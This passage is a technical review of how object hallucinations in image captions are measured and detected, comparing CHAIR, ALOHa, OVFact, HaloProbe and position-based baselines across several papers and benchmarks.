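| HAT | LA | 6.70 | – | 20.30 |
| HAT | AP | 36.85 | 48.40 | 48.62 |
| FOIL | LA | 79.00 | – | 40.00 |
| FOIL | AP | 92.50 | 80.64 | 61.35 |
| nocaps-FOIL | LA | 14.42 | – | 45.17 |
| nocaps-FOIL | AP | 58.33 | 81.31 | 69.52 |

On HAT, ALOHa located errors three times as often as CHAIR, but it still missed about four in five. A baseline with no information about the captions had an AP of 33.75, which implies that about 135 of the 400 captions were faulty. ALOHa therefore located an error in only about 27 captions, and CHAIR in about 9. Both scores are low partly because the experts also marked wrong verbs, numbers and relations, which neither metric is designed to find. ALOHa and RefCLIPScore were practically tied at detecting whether a caption contained any error.

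Most of the improvement in LA came from using a language model to find the objects. When the team turned off the graded matching, LA was still 18.66. Other researchers have also changed how CHAIR finds objects. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) uses CCEval, a version of CHAIR in which a GPT model extracts the objects, for a dataset with more crowded scenes than MS COCO.

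CHAIR clearly performed best on FOIL, where the wrong objects all come from the MS COCO categories it covers. To test a wider vocabulary, the team built nocaps-FOIL from 2,500 images, many showing objects outside those categories. They swapped one object in each caption for a related one from a set of 600 categories. ALOHa located far more of these errors than CHAIR, but RefCLIPScore was better at identifying which captions contained errors.

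One of the paper's figures for nocaps-FOIL must be wrong. ALOHa's LA was between 47.30 and 48.84 on each of the three parts of the dataset, so it can't be 45.17 for the whole. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison with CHAIR.

The paper's abstract describes the results as 13.6% more hallucinated objects than CHAIR on HAT and 30.8% more on nocaps-FOIL. These figures are percentage-point differences in LA (20.30 − 6.70 and 45.17 − 14.42). LA counts captions in which the metric found a wrong object, so a caption with three invented objects counts once.

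### OVFact and the case for references

In *OVFact*, Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues (2025) criticized ALOHa's one-to-one matching, which depends on a nearly complete list of reference objects. If the right reference is missing, the algorithm can pair an object with something unrelated. In one of their examples, it matched "sunglasses" with "cell phone". If the caption has more objects than the references, ALOHa ignores those left unmatched.

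In the farm example above, removing the fence leaves only a cow and a bicycle in the references. The best pairing then leaves out the invented horse, and the caption's score rises from 0.30 to 0.90 because the references are less complete.

Wysoczańska and colleagues also objected that ALOHa favors short captions, since fewer objects mean fewer chances of a bad match. CHAIR can give better scores to cautious captions in the same way.

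Their alternative, OVFact, checks objects against the image and needs no human references. A language model lists the objects in the caption, and two vision models look for each one in the picture. One detects separate objects, while the other labels regions such as water and sky. Precision is the share of the caption's objects that either model finds:

precision = objects found in the image ÷ objects mentioned

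To measure what the caption leaves out, the vision models also search the image for 2,792 kinds of object. For each one they find, the program takes its highest similarity to any object in the caption, and recall is the average of these values. Several detected objects can match the same caption object, so the program doesn't have to pair unrelated objects. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low, so a short, cautious caption with high precision still scores poorly if it leaves out much of the image.

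The team compared these scores with human judgments of long captions by four models. People saw two captions of the same image and chose the more accurate one. OVFact's precision agreed with their choice 72.1% of the time, and ALOHa agreed 48.6% of the time, even though it had human-written references. For descriptiveness, OVFact's recall agreed with people 80.7% of the time. The accuracy percentages for the six pairs of models are consistent with only 72 comparisons in total, with OVFact agreeing with people in 52 and ALOHa in 35. The gap is large for a sample of this size, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

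OVFact has its own weakness, which is that its vision models miss some real objects. On human-written captions from DOCCI, a dataset of detailed descriptions, they confirmed only 72% of the objects that annotators had marked. OVFact could therefore count more than a quarter of the objects in a correct description as hallucinations. This matters less when comparing two captions of the same image, since the same vision models check both, but it makes OVFact unreliable for telling a user that a particular word is wrong.

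The team also used the metrics to select training captions. Selecting with ALOHa worked no better than choosing at random. In this test, ALOHa could compare captions only with detected objects, and the ALOHa paper had already reported that it does poorly under that condition. Combining ALOHa's matching with OVFact's much larger set of detected objects improved the results, but they still fell short of OVFact's. Both the incomplete references and the one-to-one matching therefore contributed to ALOHa's poor result.

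Petryk and colleagues acknowledged that ALOHa needs references that cover the important details, and they called for research on locating errors without references. But they defended human references because people's descriptions show which details people find important, whereas a reference-free metric relies on a model's approximation of that. They also argued that reference-based metrics often transfer better to new kinds of images, because reference-free ones often need further training on human-labeled examples from the new domain.

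The survey by Sarto and colleagues partly supports each side. On FOIL, references helped metrics recognize the caption with the wrong object. PAC-S, a metric based on CLIP, chose the right caption in 91.9% of cases without references and 95.3% with them. FLEUR, which uses a vision-language model to grade the caption against the image, improved less, from 96.8% to 97.3%.

FOIL's captions are short, however, like the references. The survey found that reference-free metrics worked better on longer captions, because the references leave out much of what a detailed caption describes.

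## Detecting hallucinated words in larger models, 2026

CHAIR and ALOHa need labels or reference captions for each picture, so they can't be used to check a caption for a new photograph that has neither. Anna Rohrbach returned to this problem at TU Darmstadt with HaloProbe, a detector that estimates how likely each object word in a caption is to be correct. The HaloProbe paper, whose joint first authors were Reihaneh Zohrabi of TU Darmstadt and Hosein Hasani of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, was presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference.

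Like token-level confidence, HaloProbe scores object tokens, and a system can use the scores to choose among candidate texts. But it works with models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, whereas the OFA models all had fewer than 1 billion. The team also asked the models for detailed descriptions instead of single sentences, which leaves more room for errors. With ordinary beam search, 52.0% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions contained an invented object, as measured by CHAIR.

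### Attention and word position

When a vision-language model writes a token, its attention weights set how much each part of the image and of the earlier text influences that token. If invented objects come from learned language patterns, the image should get less weight when the model writes them. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported this effect and used attention to detect hallucinations.

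Zohrabi and colleagues checked the pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for 5,000 MS COCO images. Across all captions, correct objects received more image attention on average. But when the team compared words at the same position in the caption, hallucinated objects mostly received at least as much attention as correct ones. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data disappears or reverses within the individual groups.

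The reversal happens because image attention falls as a caption goes on, and hallucinated objects tend to come late. These invented numbers show the effect:

| | Attention early in the caption | Attention late in the caption | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct objects (80% early, 20% late) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Hallucinated objects (20% early, 80% late) | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

Hallucinated objects have higher attention in both parts of the caption but a lower average, because most of them are in the late part.

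Repetition has a similar effect. A model gives more attention to the image when it first mentions an object than when it repeats one. Captions repeat correct objects more often than hallucinated ones, so a hallucinated object at a given position is more likely to be a first mention. When the team compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention largely disappeared.

Average attention is therefore an unreliable sign of whether an object is real. Averaging removes the differences between attention heads, which each compute their own weights. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, and HaloProbe treats each head separately.

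### How HaloProbe combines the evidence

HaloProbe uses two small neural networks, *f* and *g*. For each object word in a LLaVA caption, *f* receives 4,102 numbers. Of these, 4,096 measure how strongly each attention head attends to its 20 most-attended image patches and how evenly it spreads that attention, when LLaVA writes the word and at the next step. Three more come from LLaVA's token probabilities and include the highest softmax score, which is closely related to TLC-A. The last three are the word's position, the object's repetition count and whether this is the object's first mention.

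About 84% of the objects in LLaVA's captions are correct, and the share is higher near the start. A network trained on such data could do well mostly by learning where errors usually occur, so the team balanced the training data for *f* to make correct and hallucinated objects equally common at each combination of position and repetition. Position and repetition no longer predict the answer on their own, so *f* has to learn from the attention and probability signals.

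The second network, *g*, sees only position and repetition. It learns from the natural mix of correct and hallucinated objects, and its output is the probability that an object is correct before HaloProbe considers the other signals. Bayes' rule combines the two:

p(correct) = fg ÷ (fg + (1 − f)(1 − g))

The formula works because the training was balanced, so f ÷ (1 − f) estimates how much more likely the internal signals would be for a correct object than for a hallucinated one with the same position and repetition. Multiplying this ratio by the prior odds, g ÷ (1 − g), gives the final odds that the object is correct.

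Suppose *f* is 0.2, so the internal signals count 4 to 1 against the object. If *g* is 0.9, as it might be early in a caption, the prior odds are 9 to 1 in favor. The combined odds are 9 to 4, a probability of 0.69, so HaloProbe accepts the object. If *g* is 0.5, as it might be near the end, the probability is 0.20, so HaloProbe flags the object.

### Detection results

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, HaloProbe classified 90.0% of object words correctly and had an AUROC of 93.5. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance, in percent, that a detector ranks a randomly chosen correct object above a randomly chosen hallucinated one, so guessing would score 50.

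A version of HaloProbe given random noise for every input still reached 84.6% accuracy, so the full version's accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that the full version missed about 40% of the hallucinated objects, and that roughly a quarter of the objects it flagged were not hallucinated.

Zohrabi and colleagues copied the results for rival detectors from papers that used other image samples. They considered the samples comparable, but three of the four results came from 200 images that researchers had picked because they induce hallucinations. The best of those three detectors, EAZY, was 78.8% accurate. Judging by its published figures, correct and hallucinated objects were almost equally common in that sample, so a detector could not have scored well by accepting most objects. When Zohrabi's team tested *f* on a sample with equal numbers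 of each, it was 77.6% accurate. HaloProbe's 11-point lead over EAZY could therefore come entirely from the easier mix of correct and hallucinated objects in its sample.

The fairest comparison is with the detector from *Devils in Middle Layers*, because both were measured by AUROC, which does not depend on how common errors are. That detector scored 90.2 on 500 random MS COCO images, and HaloProbe scored 3.3 points higher, though on a different random sample.

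CHAIR supplied the labels for both training and testing. A detector can therefore learn CHAIR's word-matching errors and score well by repeating them.

### Correcting the captions

The team used HaloProbe both while the model was writing a caption and after it had finished. In the team's version of beam search, the model generates five candidate continuations of up to 20 tokens each. HaloProbe scores the objects mentioned in each one, the system keeps the best continuation, and the process repeats until the caption is complete. The earlier token-level confidence method selected only among finished captions.

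The score for each continuation is

S = n(hal) + s(hal) − 0.1 × (n(corr) + s(corr))

where *n* counts the objects that HaloProbe classifies as hallucinated or correct, and *s* adds up its confidence in those classifications. The lowest score wins. One flagged object costs about as much as ten accepted objects earn, so the search strongly favors avoiding errors but still gives some credit for detail.

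| Model | CHAIRs, ordinary beam search | CHAIRs, with HaloProbe | F1, ordinary beam search | F1, with HaloProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 52.0% | 25.2% | 74.6 | 76.1 |
| Shikra | 44.2% | 19.6% | 74.5 | 74.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.6% | 10.3% | 69.2 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.8% | 15.6% | 74.9 | 75.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 34.6% | 15.0% | 73.7 | 74.0 |

F1 combines the share of mentioned objects that are correct with the share of the image's objects that the caption mentions. It hardly changed for most models, so HaloProbe did not lower error rates simply by removing detail. But since fewer of the mentioned objects were wrong, the nearly unchanged F1 also means that the captions left out slightly more of the objects in the image.

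The rates can be compared within each row but not with those in other papers. For instance, Wang and Lai's CHAIR rate for Qwen3-VL-8B was more than twice the 25.8% in the table.

In a second method, the system marks the flagged objects in a finished caption and has OpenAI's GPT-5 remove them. This cut CHAIRs for LLaVA-1.5 from 51.6% to 17.6% when the model had chosen the most likely token at each step. In one example, GPT-5 removed three of the five sentences in a description of three laptops on a kitchen counter, along with mentions of two keyboards, a mouse, a bowl, a cup and a bottle.

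Several rival methods change the model's attention weights. Zohrabi and colleagues found that one such intervention made LLaVA's captions more repetitive. The longest repeated run of tokens grew from an average of 3.2 to 7.0, and one description of a pan of food kept repeating "rice pilaf". HaloProbe leaves the model unchanged, but its beam search takes more computation with each extra candidate.

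The team also removed parts of HaloProbe to see which mattered. The last column below averages CHAIRs over the beam search and two versions of the GPT-5 editing method, all on LLaVA-1.5:

| Version | Detection AUROC | Average CHAIRs after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Full HaloProbe | 93.5 | 19.4% |
| Without attention | 82.8 | 22.0% |
| Without position and repetition | 92.1 | 36.1% |
| Without balanced training and *g* | 92.2 | 25.8% |

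Removing attention hurt detection most, while removing position and repetition hurt correction most. This is probably because AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks objects, while correction requires accepting or rejecting each one. Without position and repetition, *g* gives every word the same prior probability, so HaloProbe accepts late words too readily.

Token probabilities mattered much less, since removing them lowered AUROC only from 93.5 to 92.9. The paper cites token-level confidence but does not compare HaloProbe with it, so it gives no direct measure of how much HaloProbe improves on re-ranking by softmax scores.

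### Position as a detector

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues at Princeton showed how far position alone can go. They tested seven detection methods on six open vision-language models, using 5,000 MS COCO images and CHAIR's labels. They added a baseline that ignores both the image and the words and rates an object as more suspicious the later it first appears. These are some of the results:

| Method | What it uses | Average AUROC |
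|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Softmax score of the object's first token | 70.3 |
| Internal Confidence | The model's representations of the image | 76.2 |
| Token position | Position in the caption | 79.7 |
| PAS | Attention to the earlier part of the caption | 81.2 |
| SVAR | Attention to the image | 81.3 |

Token probability is the method in the study most similar to TLC-A. The two rank objects identically when the object names are single tokens. Position did better than token probability on all six models, although the gap depends on the images. On Objects365, another photograph dataset, the averages were 66.0 for position and 63.9 for token probability.

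*Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025), by Nick Jiang, Anish Kachinthaya, Suzanne Petryk and Yossi Gandelsman, introduced Internal Confidence. Rohrbach was not an author of the paper, but the method is partly linked to the Berkeley work through Petryk and Kachinthaya, who had also worked on ALOHa. It computes which words the model would produce if it treated its internal representation of each image patch as text. If no patch, at any layer, gives a high probability to the name of an object the model mentions, that object is probably hallucinated.

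To find out which methods depend on position, the Princeton team selected objects mentioned in the fifth sentence of a caption or later and changed the preceding text in two ways. In the removal test, they deleted all the earlier sentences, which moved the object to the front. In the replacement test, they swapped those sentences for bland ones of similar length, such as a remark that the composition is balanced. Both changes remove the original context, but only removal changes the object's position much. A method that relies on position should rate the object as less likely to be hallucinated after removal, but its rating should stay about the same after replacement.

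SVAR and PAS behaved this way. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 93% of the fall in SVAR's scores and 98% of the fall in PAS's. The scores depended less on position in newer models. Internal Confidence did not change, because it doesn't use the caption's earlier text. Token probability moved in the opposite direction and made the objects seem more likely to be hallucinated, probably because the words were less predictable without their original context.

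The team then asked the models to describe the smallest or least obvious things first. Hallucinations appeared earlier in the captions, and SVAR and PAS fell close to chance on LLaVA-1.5-13B. They also dropped markedly on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, but less on the other three models. A blind person might well make a similar request, to ask about small details that a general description would leave until last.

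### What this means for TLC-A and HaloProbe

The results are mixed for TLC-A. Softmax scores detect hallucinated words poorly in long captions from these models, and a rule that ignores the picture does better. But the scores do depend on the picture. When Chen and colleagues kept the captions and replaced the images with blank gray ones, detection by token probability fell to chance or below, as it should for a method that uses the image. Detection by SVAR and PAS hardly changed on the LLaVA models.

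Token probability also did about as well as the more complex methods at detecting hallucinations that disappeared when the image was blank. The more complex methods were better mainly at catching errors that the model would have made without a picture.

Softmax scores can still help when combined with other signals. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position alone reached an average precision of 0.51. Combining it with the five methods that use a model's internals raised this to 0.66, and adding token probability and a related measure of uncertainty raised it to 0.71. Adding these two measures helped little on newer models such as Qwen3.5-9B.

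The Princeton study did not test HaloProbe or TLC-L, because it left out detectors that need training. But its findings bear on HaloProbe, which uses position openly in *g* and takes most of its other inputs from attention. HaloProbe's own results show that it does more than track position. With only position, repetition and first mention as useful inputs, its AUROC was 81.7, well below the full 93.5. On a test sample with equal numbers of correct and hallucinated objects at each position, *f* still had an AUROC of 87.7. (Repetition could still have helped there, since the team balanced that sample only for position.)

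HaloProbe is still unreliable when hallucinations occur in unusual places. Zohrabi and colleagues tested it on hallucinated objects near the start of captions and correct ones near the end. Its accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 52.7% for a classifier trained in the ordinary way. Balanced training clearly helped, but HaloProbe was still not much better than guessing.

Asking for small objects first could cause the same problem, because *g* would still treat early words as safe. In the earlier example, a *g* of 0.9 led HaloProbe to accept an object it would have rejected at 0.5. Since *g* has only two inputs, retraining it on captions written for the new request should be easy, but someone would have to label those captions first. Neither paper tested this.

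### The strongest models

All the models in these experiments are small and open. HaloProbe can't run directly on the leading commercial models, because it needs attention weights that their developers don't expose. An open model could score another model's captions instead, as TLC-A can. Chen and colleagues tried this with two of their methods on four open models but drew no strong conclusions.

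Evidence on the strongest models comes mostly from question answering. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, some with images. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with errors on text. The team built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the 73% applies to a set of questions chosen for their difficulty.

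Models also made persistent errors in perception on other recent tests. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models initially tested answered the same 461 of 2,876 visual questions incorrectly in all three runs. The paper later added results for OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, which this count excludes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributed 53% of 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models to visual perception. In 20% of the failures, the main cause was misidentifying an object, person or role, the category closest to object hallucination.

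These tests require specific answers, while captioning leaves open which objects to mention. A captioning model can leave out an object when its confidence is low, or add one without being prompted. The results show that perception is still a weak point in the strongest models, but they don't measure how often those models' captions include invented objects.
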